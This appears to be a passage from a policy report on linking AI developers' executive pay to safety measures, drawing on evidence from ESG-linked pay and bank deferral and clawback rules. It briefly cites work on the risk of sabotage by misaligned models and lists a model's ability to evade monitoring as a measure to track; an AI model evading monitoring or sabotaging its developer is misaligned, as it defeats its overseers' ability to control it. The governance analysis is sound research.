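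If overworked reviewers wrongly dismiss flags when they have no financial reason to, they will probably do so more often when a dismissal protects someone's bonus. A board can check for this by having someone outside the team re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags. It should also track what proportion of flags staff dismiss, how long unresolved faults have been open, and how many faults return after repair. Anthropic responded to mistaken dismissals by tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

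With those checks, repair time probably suits a formula better than the other measures. But it covers only faults that somebody has found. A team that stops searching will have fewer faults to fix and more time to fix each one, so its score should improve.

### Money and compute spent on safety

A board that can't measure safety may be tempted to measure spending on it instead. A company's budget and its division of computing power both give some indication of its priorities. Computing power is scarce, so safety researchers and product teams compete for it.

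The company decides what counts as safety spending. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research, of which $100 million goes to safety. If it relabels $50 million of reliability work as safety, the share rises from 10% to 15% without anyone changing what they do. It is often unclear which work should count. For example, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy between April and early summer 2026. Protecting a powerful model from attackers is clearly safety work, but keeping a paid service online is mostly commercial, and the same engineer may do both in a week.

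Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define which uses of computing power make models more capable. They wanted a definition that companies couldn't avoid by adjusting or redescribing their work. They concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and chose to count doubtful work as capabilities work. A compensation committee could likewise treat any doubtful spending as ordinary business.

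Relabelling other work as safety work tends to show up elsewhere in the accounts. If the safety share rises but the product teams have as many people and as much computing power as before, the committee should ask where the extra safety work came from. It should also ask for last year's figure recalculated under this year's definition.

Even with a sound definition, the committee would still be rewarding teams for how much they spend. A team would raise its score by wasting computing power and lower it by finding a cheaper way to run the same tests. Microsoft's figure of 34,000 engineers had the same weakness. A minimum budget can protect safety staff from cuts, but a bonus for exceeding it mostly rewards spending.

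### Outside auditors' findings

Executives find it harder to influence the conclusions of outside auditors than those of their own employees. Auditors can also search for failures that aren't on any list, which a bonus tied to listed tests discourages. Sometimes preparing for an audit is enough to reveal a problem, as when Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing for METR.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic published an internal review of the report and a separate outside review by METR. In its later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld some passages from the public, but said it would show them to some external reviewers and ask whether withholding them was appropriate.

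An executive whose bonus fell with each adverse finding would have reasons to resist a thorough audit. Without lying to the auditors or changing their report, she could favour a lenient auditor, define the task narrowly, hand over material late or keep a troublesome model out of the review. If Anthropic had given METR fewer transcripts, nobody might have noticed that some were missing.

A clean audit report should come with a description of what the auditors asked for and what they got. The committee can watch for a change of auditor after a critical report, a shrinking audit scope and long delays in answering auditors' requests. It would do better to base pay on the auditors' access and the company's response to findings than on the number of findings. An executive could then earn her full bonus in a year with many findings, provided she gave the auditors access and dealt with what they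 found.

### Making a measure harder to game

The usual advice is to use several measures at once, which works when gaming one measure worsens the result on another. A company that searches less to keep its incident count low will score badly on a measure of how much it searched, and a team that dismisses faults to meet a deadline will score badly when someone re-examines the dismissals. Using two measures that are both based on listed tests gives no such protection. Kaplan's proposal for limiting capability takes the better approach by tracking loss together with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

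In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if staff can move effort freely between two tasks and the company needs both, it has to pay the same for a unit of effort on each, or everyone will do the better-paid one. A generous reward for searching could therefore leave the listed tests undone. Adding measures also weakens the incentive behind each one. The head of product's safety goal is worth $75,000, so splitting it among six measures leaves $12,500 for each, and she may reasonably ignore the most troublesome one.

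Choosing the measure at the end of the year makes it harder to prepare only for what will be measured. Suppose a committee names ten areas of risk in January, draws two by lot in December, and pays the bonus only if both are in good order. A team that has put five of the areas in good order has a 22% chance of passing (5/10 × 4/9), while one that has done so for nine has an 80% chance. The team has reason to work on all ten, since it can't tell in advance which areas are safe to neglect. The draw needs to be random, because a committee that chose freely could pick the areas where an executive it likes did well.

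The disadvantage is that the team with nine areas in order still loses its bonus one year in five through bad luck. In the multitask model, the bonus is weaker when it depends more on luck, because people who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it. The method suits evaluations particularly well, because a developer can't train a model on a test that outsiders haven't yet written.

A gate gives staff who have already met a 90% standard no reason to inflate the figure to 98%, but it gives a team at 89% a strong reason to find one more percentage point. If failure costs the head of product her whole $500,000 bonus, she gains nearly seven times as much by fudging the result as she would if the goal were worth $75,000. Anthropic's old capability thresholds worked like gates, and the consequences of crossing one discouraged the company from declaring that it had. A gate is safer when it depends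 on a fact that people can't easily dispute, such as whether auditors received the model three weeks before release.

A gate can also work without money. When Anthropic moved engineers to security and related work in 2026, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous job, and it paused most new product features in the meantime. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often restrict competing work when they can't measure the work they want. The engineers had less reason to rush back because there were few launches to work on. They still had a reason to declare the criteria met, so someone else needed to check.

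Outside verification helps with nearly every measure, but it can only confirm that a number is correct under its definition. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read a developer's training methods and data to detect whether it had gamed perplexity, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, they doubt that auditors could always say what counts as gaming. A company might have good technical reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, even if the change makes its perplexity look worse. The board has to settle such questions when it defines the measure, before tying pay to it.

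The remaining option is to let directors judge the year as a whole. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems. That month could have scored terribly on a scorecard because known faults jumped and research was delayed, but a sensible director would probably count it in the executives' favour.

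Executives can also persuade directors to give a favorable score, especially when the executives know far more about the models. If directors publish only the score, outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Directors could reduce the risk by writing down in January what evidence they will consider, hearing from safety staff without executives present, and publishing their reasons with the score.

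## Setting weights and targets: evidence from ESG-linked pay

Once a board has chosen a safety measure, it has to decide how much pay should depend on it and what result should earn the full amount. ESG-linked pay offers the most evidence on both decisions. Hundreds of large companies have used it for goals such as lower emissions, a more diverse staff and fewer injuries, and US companies have to explain their executives' bonuses to shareholders every year.

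### Four ways to attach a goal

*Feet to the Fire* (Hempel, Kirkham and colleagues, 2023) describes four methods for linking bonuses to an ESG goal. A fixed weight gives the goal its own share of the bonus. A scorecard, in the paper's narrower sense, puts the goal in a group that shares one weight. A multiplier (companies usually call it a modifier) raises or lowers the whole bonus by a limited percentage after the committee has scored everything else. Under discretion, directors decide at the end of the year what the result is worth.

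Suppose an executive has a target bonus of $1 million, hits every other goal exactly and gets halfway to her safety goal. The terms below are invented, and pay falls in proportion to the shortfall:

| Method | Terms | Bonus paid | Cost of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Safety counts for 15% | $925,000 | $75,000 |
| Scorecard | Safety is one of three equal goals sharing 15% | $975,000 | $25,000 |
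| Multiplier | Safety moves the bonus by up to 10% either way | $950,000 | $50,000 |
| Discretion | Directors control 15% | $850,000 to $1 million | $0 to $150,000 |

Many plans also set a threshold below which a goal earns nothing. If the threshold were 80% of the safety target, meeting half the target would earn nothing for safety, and the fixed-weight bonus would drop to $850,000. If reaching 80% paid half the safety money, moving from 79% to 80% would be worth $75,000, which would create the same kind of temptation as a gate.

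With a multiplier, the size of the penalty depends on how much the executive's other goals earned her. If they had earned $1.5 million, she would lose $75,000 for the same shortfall, but if they had earned nothing, there would be no bonus to reduce. This is partly an advantage for an AI developer, because the penalty grows in a year of lucrative launches, when the temptation to hurry is probably greatest.

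Hempel and colleagues consider a fixed weight the strongest incentive and discretion the weakest. They cite figures from the pay consultancy Semler Brossy on how companies attach ESG goals to annual bonuses: 40% used scorecards, 26% fixed weights, 21% discretion and 14% multipliers. Scorecards, the most common method, dilute each goal by making it share a weight with others.

### How much pay depends on the goals

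*ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) examined the proxy statements of S&P 500 companies for the 2023 season. Of these companies, 315 (63%) tied some executive pay to ESG goals, and 304 of them did so in the annual bonus. The ESG goals determined an average of 15% of the bonus. But the bonus was only about 18% of a typical chief executive's target pay, so the goals determined about 2.5% of the total.

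The figure for information technology was 1.2%, almost the same as the 1.25% of Satya Nadella's target pay that depended on security. Only 48 companies put ESG goals in their long-term equity awards, and those goals affected an average of 6.8% of the chief executive's pay.

Other estimates vary with the sample and the method. In *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024) calculated that 277 chief executives actually earned an average of $407,000, or 4.3% of their pay, from environmental and social goals in 2021. Hempel and colleagues cite lower figures from the law professor David Walker, who found an average of 1.1% and a median of 0.2% at companies that had committed to helping people other than shareholders.

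A board can still use a small sum to signal its priorities to executives, and Badawi and Bartlett mention research suggesting that bonus plans help executives work toward the same goals. But 97.5% of the money depends on other things, so a chief executive could reasonably conclude that the board wants those more.

### Targets that executives rarely miss

Badawi and Bartlett also recorded whether companies hit their targets. Research assistants marked each one as missed, met or exceeded, and the scholars used an AI model to check for errors. Where a company had folded an ESG goal into a vague assessment of an executive's year, they left it out unless the proxy statement made the result clear. That left 247 companies with ESG results in their annual bonuses and 479 with financial results:

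| Result | ESG targets | Financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded all | 188 companies (76%) | 212 companies (44%) |
| Missed some | 53 companies (21%) | 160 companies (33%) |
| Missed all | 6 companies (2%) | 107 companies (22%) |

The number of targets in each plan can't explain this pattern. A company with many ESG targets would be less likely to miss them all, but also less likely to hit them all.

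The difference seems to come from targets that were simply "met" rather than exceeded. Companies exceeded all their ESG targets about as often as all their financial ones (39% against 42%), but 27% simply "met" every ESG target, while only 1% did so for financial targets. Revenue almost never lands exactly on its target, so a plain "met" usually reflects someone's judgement. Microsoft's directors, for example, once credited Nadella with carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees", and it's hard to say what would have counted as missing that goal.

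Badawi and Bartlett considered two explanations. Companies might have set ambitious goals and worked hard to reach them, in which case ESG rating agencies should have noticed. Or weak boards might have let executives set easy goals, in which case shareholders might have objected.

One study compared ESG ratings from three agencies in 2021 and 2023. In most of its tests, the ratings of companies that hit all their ESG targets improved no more than those of other companies. The exception was a comparison using London Stock Exchange Group ratings, in which these companies gained 1.7 points. But companies gained slightly more, 2.1 points, just for having an ESG goal in the bonus plan.

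Shareholder votes on executive pay suggest that the ESG goals were easy. An extra 10 percentage points of opposition was associated with a 4.4-point higher chance that the company had hit all its ESG targets, with no significant link for financial targets. Companies with ESG goals in their bonus plans faced, if anything, slightly less opposition than companies without them, so shareholders don't seem to have disliked ESG goals as such.

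### Whether the targets were really easy

Ana Albuquerque of Boston University questioned these conclusions in her discussion of *ESG Overperformance?* at a conference in June 2025 (Albuquerque, 2025). She suggested that executives might work equally hard on both kinds of target but have more control over the ESG ones. A company has more control over whether it runs a training programme than over whether customers buy its products. She also pointed out that the 247 companies might not be typical, because companies that disclose their results may differ from those that don't, and that shareholders voting against a pay package might have disliked some other part of it.

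Her point about the votes seems right, since few shareholders would reject a whole pay package over 2.5% of the chief executive's pay. Selective disclosure is a weaker objection. Even if all 57 companies with unclear results had missed every ESG target, the share of companies missing every target would rise only to 21%, about the same as for financial targets, and the share hitting every target would still be 62%.

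The possibility that executives simply have more control over ESG results is harder to rule out. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, 30 missed a worker safety target, usually one based on the recordable injury rate. The oil and gas company EOG Resources, for example, beat its methane and flaring targets but missed its injury target. Badawi and Bartlett think executives miss these targets more often because the measure is standard and public, so a company can't easily choose a flattering definition. But injuries depend partly on luck, which would fit Albuquerque's explanation just as well.

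A later result counts slightly against the idea that ESG goals are mostly for show. When they presented *ESG Overperformance?* again, Badawi and Bartlett (2025) reported findings on 1,719 companies outside the S&P 500. Only about 24% had ESG-linked pay, and their executives hit the targets less often than S&P 500 executives did. Companies in financial trouble were more likely to have such goals but less likely to pay out on them. These results are preliminary, and an AI model coded the data.

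For an AI developer, the argument about control means that a high success rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, because safety process measures are supposed to be within an executive's power. A board should ask whether the executive would have reached the target without the pay incentive, which can't be determined from the success rate alone.

### Formulas and discretion

Michaely and colleagues studied which kinds of ESG-linked pay come with better results. They collected pay disclosures from most listed US companies for 2006 to 2021, covering 52,690 company-years. They called a scheme explicit if it had at least one numerical target and a fixed formula linking the result to pay. Xcel Energy, for instance, based 30% of its long-term incentive pay on cutting carbon dioxide emissions. They called a scheme implicit if it had only descriptive goals or let directors decide how results affected pay.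 Apple's directors, for example, could raise or lower bonuses by as much as 10% for ESG performance.

The version posted in 2026 reports that formulas did better where a company could measure the result precisely. Relative to their size, companies with an explicit emissions target emitted about 41% less than the sample average. Companies with looser targets did no better than those with none.

The safety results follow the same pattern. Explicit targets were associated with about 0.5 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, in a sample that averaged 2.1, while looser targets made no difference. The gap between explicit and looser targets could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about one injury per 100 workers. Companies also report these injuries themselves, so some of the improvement may not be real.

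For goals that are hard to measure, such as developing talent or helping local communities, looser schemes and explicit formulas were both associated with better results. Companies with looser goals for reporting on social issues scored 19% higher on that subject than companies with no such goals, and companies with explicit goals scored 11% higher, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting* claimed in an earlier abstract that looser schemes "can even outperform" formulas on hard-to-measure goals, but its newer figures show only that they do about as well. The outcomes are also scores from rating agencies, which may partly reflect how well a company describes itself.

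Discretion had two drawbacks. Executives hit all their targets in 85% of the looser schemes, compared with 62% of the explicit ones. Chief executives whose companies used only loose, hard-to-measure goals also earned 6% to 9% more, depending on the estimate, than those without any ESG goals. Neither financial results nor ESG performance explained the extra pay, and explicit schemes were not associated with higher pay.

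The study compares each company with its own record in other years, but it can't show that the pay scheme caused the improvement, because a board may adopt an emissions target around the time it decides to close a coal plant.

Emissions suit a pay formula because the number is very close to the harm the board wants to reduce. An AI evaluation score is just as exact but is a much less direct measure of harm, so its precision alone doesn't justify using it in a formula.

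A few AI measures probably qualify, such as repair times for known faults and auditors' access to models. A committee would have to judge most of the rest, including how seriously a team looked for failures that nobody had listed and whether an executive delayed a launch when the evidence was worrying. Discretion only works if executives trust directors to reward that sort of decision months later. Directors must also be willing to give bad scores, and the 85% success rate suggests that many aren't.

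### Studies that found benefits

The best-known favourable study is Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*. They followed S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013, as the share with social or environmental goals in executive pay rose from 12% to 37%. After adopting such goals, companies focused more on the long term, reduced their toxic emissions, obtained more green patents and became more valuable relative to their assets. The effects were stronger where the goals made up a larger share of pay.

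Better-run companies might be the ones that choose such pay, so Flammer and colleagues used state laws that let directors consider people other than shareholders. These laws made companies more likely to adopt the goals, for reasons that should have had little to do with how any one company was run. However, directors with that freedom could also approve cleaner equipment without changing anyone's bonus, and the method would then wrongly attribute the resulting improvements to bonuses.

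Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2022) studied 4,395 companies in 21 countries in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*. Executive pay goals specifically about emissions were associated with lower carbon emissions, but having an ESG goal of any kind was not. Companies with ESG goals also improved on two of the three ratings tested, but not in profits or share returns. Cohen and colleagues describe these results as "not statistically strong". The pay at stake was also small. At companies with ESG goals, a 1% cut in emissions was associated with about 0.05% more cash pay, so an executive earning $2 million in salary and bonus would gain about $10,000 from cutting emissions by 10%.

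The newer study *Rewarding Green Goals* (Loaiza and Probst, 2026) found no clear benefit from adding environmental goals to chief executives' bonuses. In global data from 2015 to 2024, the effects on companies' emissions were small and not statistically significant. Loaiza and Probst note that the goals usually made up a minor part of total pay.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The favourable results are strongest for specific targets with more pay tied to them, and a study that averages over every kind of environmental goal will include many that are vague or tied to very little pay. But even a specific target can mislead if companies move the problem elsewhere. Michaely and colleagues cite research that associates climate-linked pay with companies outsourcing their emissions. An AI developer with a target for incidents could likewise move risky work to a contractor, so the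 target should cover contractors too.

### The case against ESG-linked pay

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, also legal scholars, made the most prominent case against ESG-linked pay in 2022. They argued that outsiders can rarely tell whether an ESG goal was demanding or whether executives met it, which makes the goals a convenient way to disguise excessive pay. They also argued, as Hempel and colleagues summarise it, that executives with two missions can avoid answering for either. An executive who misses her profit target can point to her social achievements, and vice versa.

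Cohen and colleagues reply that their evidence doesn't fit the first argument. Companies with ESG goals did not overpay their chief executives by the usual benchmarks, and they had more independent directors. Badawi and Bartlett likewise found no significant link between hitting every ESG target and the usual signs of an entrenched chief executive. Michaely and colleagues' finding of higher pay suggests that Bebchuk and Tallarita were right about companies with loose goals that are hard to measure. Many AI safety goals would also be loose and hard to measure.

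The second argument is especially awkward for an AI developer. Its board may want executives to give up some revenue for safety, and it then has to distinguish revenue lost through caution from revenue lost through bad management. Asking executives to record the reason for each delay when they decide on it would help, because excuses are easier to invent at the end of the year.

Bebchuk and Tallarita accept that clear, objective and standardised measures reduce the danger. AI developers don't yet have an equivalent of the standard injury rate.

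### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

By 2024, more than three quarters of S&P 500 companies had ESG measures in their executive pay, up from two thirds in 2021, according to Tonello, Hodgson and Jones in *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies*. (Their count is higher than Badawi and Bartlett's, probably because they define ESG more broadly.) Companies then cut back on diversity goals under pressure from conservative activists and the Trump administration. *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics* (Kerber, 2025) reported that, by one consultancy's count, the share of S&P 500 companies using them fell from 52% to 22% in a year. But *Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continue* (2026), by another consultancy, WTW, put the share at about a third and described ESG goals overall as stable.

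Hodgson and Jones's *What Companies Reward* found that between 2023 and 2025 companies used broad ESG labels and environmental goals less in annual bonuses, and used governance goals and directors' discretion more. In 2026, the largest companies removed sustainability goals more often than any other kind, according to the newsletter proxypro (2026) in *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?* The article discusses Airbnb, which narrowed its annual bonus goals to revenue growth and margins after its executives scored 100% in every category in 2025.

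Some companies presented removing ESG factors from pay as a success. Intelligize's *Regulators and Companies Lining Up Against DEI, ESG Programs* reports that Procter & Gamble said its ESG factor had "served its purpose" and that Mastercard cited significant progress. Both statements may be true, but a board could say the same about a safety goal in the year it became expensive. That would be harder if the board had promised to keep the goal for, say, four years.

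### How to recognise a demanding target

A record of misses is good evidence that a target is difficult. In a given year, 22% of the companies in Badawi and Bartlett's sample missed all their financial targets. If a safety target were equally hard and each year were independent, a company would have about an 8% chance of going ten years without a miss (0.78¹⁰). A new target has no record, but a board can test it against the last few years' results. If the company would have met the target every year, it would be paying people for what they were already doing.

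This test doesn't suit minimum standards, such as giving auditors the model before release. Executives should always meet these, so the board wants to see a long run of passes.

The company should also publish the threshold. Astec Industries told shareholders that 15% of its annual cash bonus depended on having fewer than 1.26 injuries per 100 full-time workers, a target anyone can compare with earlier years. The food company Mondelez reported only that it was "at expected progress" on its diversity goals, without giving the targets. US rules let a company withhold a target if disclosure would harm it competitively, and AI developers will be tempted to use that exemption. Some security figures might help attackers, but a developer could usually publish the threshold after the year ends.

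Badawi and Bartlett suggest that companies set easy ESG goals partly because missing a goal looks like a lack of commitment. An AI developer would face the same worry, since missing a safety target would make a bad headline. Directors could reduce the embarrassment by saying at the start how often they expect executives to miss the target.

Finally, the weight has to be large enough to notice. Xcel's emissions goal was worth $1.89 million at target. The hypothetical head of product has $75,000 at stake on safety. That is 3.75% of her yearly pay if a quarter of her $4 million equity award counts towards each year, which is above the average for ESG goals, but a 1.9% rise in the share price would make up for losing it. If 30% of each year's equity also depended on safety, she would have $375,000 at stake, and the share price would have to rise about 9% to make up for losing that.

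A larger weight also gives people more reason to game the measure. One company that Hempel and colleagues interviewed raised its climate goal from 5% to 20% of the bonus, and several tested their measures before tying pay to them. Such a test shows whether the data are reliable, but people may behave differently once their bonuses depend on the result. A board should therefore recheck the measure each time it raises the weight.

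## Holding pay back and reclaiming it: evidence from banking

Companies usually pay an annual bonus a few months after the year ends, so it can't reflect a failure that surfaces three years later. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries required banks to hold back part of their senior staff's pay for several years. Some also required banks to be able to reclaim money they had already paid.

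### What bank executives had cashed in before 2008

The investment bank Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy that September. James Cayne, who had run Bear Stearns, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their January 2007 peak, and Richard Fuld, who had run Lehman, lost about $931 million on paper. Some commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the banks' risk-taking, because nobody would knowingly gamble away that much.

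That account left out the money the executives had already taken home. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added it up for the top five executives at each bank, in January 2009 dollars:

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses | over $300 million | over $150 million |
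| Sales of shares and options | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Total cash taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |

Neither bank reclaimed any of the bonuses. Each bank's executive team had sold more shares in the years before the collapse than it still held at the end. Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while the executives made large net gains.

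Bebchuk and colleagues argue that good short-term results turned into cash that nobody could take back, which gave the executives a reason to improve those results even if it made a disaster more likely later. They accept that the executives would have made far more if the banks had survived, and that the executives kept so many shares that they can't have expected the collapse.

Owning shares does not seem to have made bank executives more careful before the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did no better in the crisis than other banks and may have done worse. The median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his total pay for 2006. When a chief executive's wealth was one standard deviation more dependent on the share price, the bank's share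 return in 2007 and 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and options were not associated with worse results.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no sign that chief executives sold their shares in 2007 and 2008 to escape the crash. This is compatible with the figures for Bear Stearns and Lehman, most of which come from sales in earlier years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives took risks they expected the market to welcome, and misjudged how those risks would turn out. But Bhagat and Bolton (2011), who studied 14 of the largest US financial institutions, mostly agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues and doubted that unforeseen risk explained the losses.

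Deferring bank executives' pay would have kept more of their money at stake, which matters if they knew they were taking large risks. It would have done much less about risks they failed to notice. Many of them already had fortunes in their own banks' shares, so an AI developer shouldn't expect much extra caution from simply making its executives wait longer for shares.

### The rules that followed

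The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, set the general pattern in 2009. Its *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* asked large banks to defer 40% to 60% of senior staff's variable pay (bonuses and other pay that depends on results) for at least three years, and a higher share for the most senior people. The document called pay "one factor among many" in the financial crisis. The Board's web summary, *Compensation Practices*, now calls it "a key contributing factor".

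Large US banks moved quickly to defer incentive pay under pressure from their supervisors. The Federal Reserve's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011) found that the banks it reviewed deferred more than 60% of senior executives' incentive pay on average. US regulators proposed compulsory deferral in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but did not complete a rule.

The UK's rules on deferring bankers' pay were stricter than most countries', but it has recently loosened them. Under the old rules, the highest-paid senior managers waited up to seven years for deferred pay, then another six to 12 months before they could sell any shares in it, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum to four years for everyone whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risks. Banks must now defer 40% of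 the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. The new rules became mandatory on January 1, 2026, for banks whose performance year is the calendar year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform*.

The change is larger than it sounds, because deferred pay now starts going out after one year, whereas some senior managers used to wait three. Here is what the minimum terms mean for a senior manager with a £1 million bonus:

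| £1 million bonus | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| When it pays out | Years 3 to 7 | Years 1 to 4 |
| Left to cancel just after the third anniversary | £480,000 | £117,000 |

The Prudential Regulation Authority chose a four-year deferral period partly because of its own analysis of how long bad decisions took to come to light. About 70% of adverse outcomes surfaced within four years of the decision, but fewer than half did within three. By the time a typical problem appears, most of the deferred money has therefore been paid out. To make up for this, the regulator expects banks to freeze all of a person's unvested awards during an investigation and lets them cut awards from years unrelated to the failure. Banks must also be able to claw pay back for seven to ten years.

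UK banks can use malus or clawback for a serious failure of risk management as well as for misconduct. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025) gives guidance on both. An AI developer could adopt the risk-management ground almost word for word, because it covers a badly run safety programme even if nobody broke a rule and the company lost no money.

The US clawback rule is much narrower. SEC Rule 10D-1 requires listed companies to recover incentive pay from current and former executives if the pay was based on figures that the company later restated (National Law Review, *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule*, 2026). The rule covers pay from the previous three years and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong.

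The hypothetical head of product earns $250,000 for meeting her revenue goal. If the company later discovers that it overstated revenue, it has to take back the part of that bonus she wouldn't have earned on the correct figure. The rule doesn't apply if the revenue was real but came from a dangerous model. It also doesn't cover her $75,000 safety bonus, even if someone invented the test results, because that bonus didn't depend on a financial measure. For the same reason, it doesn't cover stock units that vest only with time.

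Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) listed clawback requirements among the areas the SEC might reconsider. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, covers pay disclosure and is not yet final. So as of December 2026, a listed developer such as Anthropic must still have a policy for clawing back pay if it restates its accounts, but its board can decide whether to have one for safety failures.

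### How quickly deferred pay runs out

Suppose an executive earns a bonus of $2 million. The company pays 40% of it, or $800,000, at once and the other $1.2 million in five equal yearly parts of $240,000. The amount the board can still cancel depends on when a serious fault comes to light:

| Fault surfaces just after | Company can cancel | Company would have to reclaim |
|---|---|---|
| The first payment | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
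| Deferred part 1 | $0.96 million | $1.04 million |
| Deferred part 3 | $0.48 million | $1.52 million |
| Deferred part 5 | Nothing | $2 million |

The company could describe this plan as deferring 60% of the bonus for five years, but after three years only 24% of the bonus is left to cancel. If the company instead paid the whole $1.2 million at the end of year five, it could still cancel all of it after three years. The executive would wait an average of two years longer for her deferred money, so she would probably ask for a larger bonus. A board comparing deferral plans should look at how much money it could still cancel in each year, because plans of the same length can differ widely in that amount.

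### Cancelling is easier than reclaiming

The company can cancel the last $480,000 simply by withholding it, and if the executive objects, she has to bring the case. Recovering the other $1.52 million means pursuing her for money she has paid tax on and may have spent on a house. She may also have moved abroad, divorced or gone bankrupt. A board that expects an expensive and embarrassing lawsuit may decide not to try, and an executive who expects the board to give up won't be much deterred.

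Several leading AI developers are based in California, where the labour code generally forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid. The state's courts have been more willing to let companies keep pay that has not vested. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court ruled against a stockbroker who had lost his restricted shares by resigning before they vested, holding that he had not yet earned them. The case concerned a resignation, so it doesn't settle what would happen after a safety failure, but it suggests that a developer should write its safety conditions into an award before granting it.

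Banks rarely announce the smaller cases in which they reclaim pay, so it is hard to establish how often they do it. The best-known cases are scandals, and much of the money came from awards that the bank still held. Barclays froze the unvested awards of its former chief executive, Jes Staley, while regulators investigated how he had described his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. It cancelled £17.8 million of these awards in October 2023, almost two years after he left. Wells Fargo took more than $180 million from executives over unauthorised customer accounts, also mostly by cancelling awards.

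### What happened when companies adopted clawbacks

Many US companies adopted clawbacks for faulty accounts before the SEC required them, so researchers could compare these companies with ones that hadn't. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2012) found that companies restated their accounts less often after adopting a clawback. Their auditors also charged lower fees, which suggests they saw less risk of errors.

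The same four researchers later found a less encouraging explanation. Executives can raise reported profits through aggressive accounting or by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research and advertising until the year ends. Only the accounting can lead to a restatement. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (2015) reported that companies with clawbacks relied less on aggressive accounting and more on changes to the business, so the total amount of manipulation did not fall. Profits and share prices improved at first, but the gains later reversed.

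Companies that adopt clawbacks may differ from others in ways these comparisons don't account for. Still, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of unmeasured tasks predicts this pattern. If an AI developer can cancel pay only for harm caused by models it has released to the public, its executives will have less reason to worry about dangerous models used inside the company. The conditions for losing pay need to cover internal use and work by contractors too.

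### Why a longer wait can backfire

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that keeping people's pay at risk for longer doesn't always make them more careful.

In the model, a bank manager can put more or less effort into managing risk. Shareholders can't see her effort, but it affects the bank's chance of failing for years afterwards. They therefore pay her a bonus if the bank survives until a certain date. With a later date, they learn more about how careful she was, but the bonus is worth less to her because she has to wait and because the bank may fail through no fault of her own.

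A rule that makes shareholders wait longer before paying bonuses still lets them change the size of the bonus or move money into salary. Its effect therefore depends on how it changes the cost of getting executives to be careful. Suppose shareholders who want ordinary care would pay bonuses after three years, while those who want great care would wait five. A four-year minimum makes ordinary care more expensive without changing the cost of great care, so some shareholders will switch to great care.

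A much longer minimum delay makes both bonuses more expensive, and it adds most to the larger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank must offer a manager $1 million for ordinary care and $3 million for great care. If a very long delay means the bank has to raise each bonus by half to keep it as attractive, the extra cost of great care rises from $2 million to $3 million, and shareholders will be less willing to pay it. In the model, a sufficiently long minimum delay always reduces the manager's effort.

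In the model, a moderate delay reliably makes the manager more careful only if she has good offers elsewhere. Those offers determine the value of her total pay, so shareholders can't get more care just by raising the bonus. They have to make it depend on a longer record instead. Without such offers, the effect of a delay depends on how quickly failures reveal carelessness. Adding a clawback changes little, because shareholders who must wait four years to pay a bonus will already make it depend on the bank surviving that long. They can also avoid the clawback by paying more in salary. The UK regulator evidently thinks deferral affects the split between bonuses and salary too, since it expects its shorter deferral periods to encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in fixed pay.

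In their summary of the work, Hoffmann and colleagues call bad pay contracts a symptom of bank shareholders wanting too much risk because they expect a government bailout. The researchers would rather make shareholders put up more of their own money. The closest equivalent for AI would be to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause.

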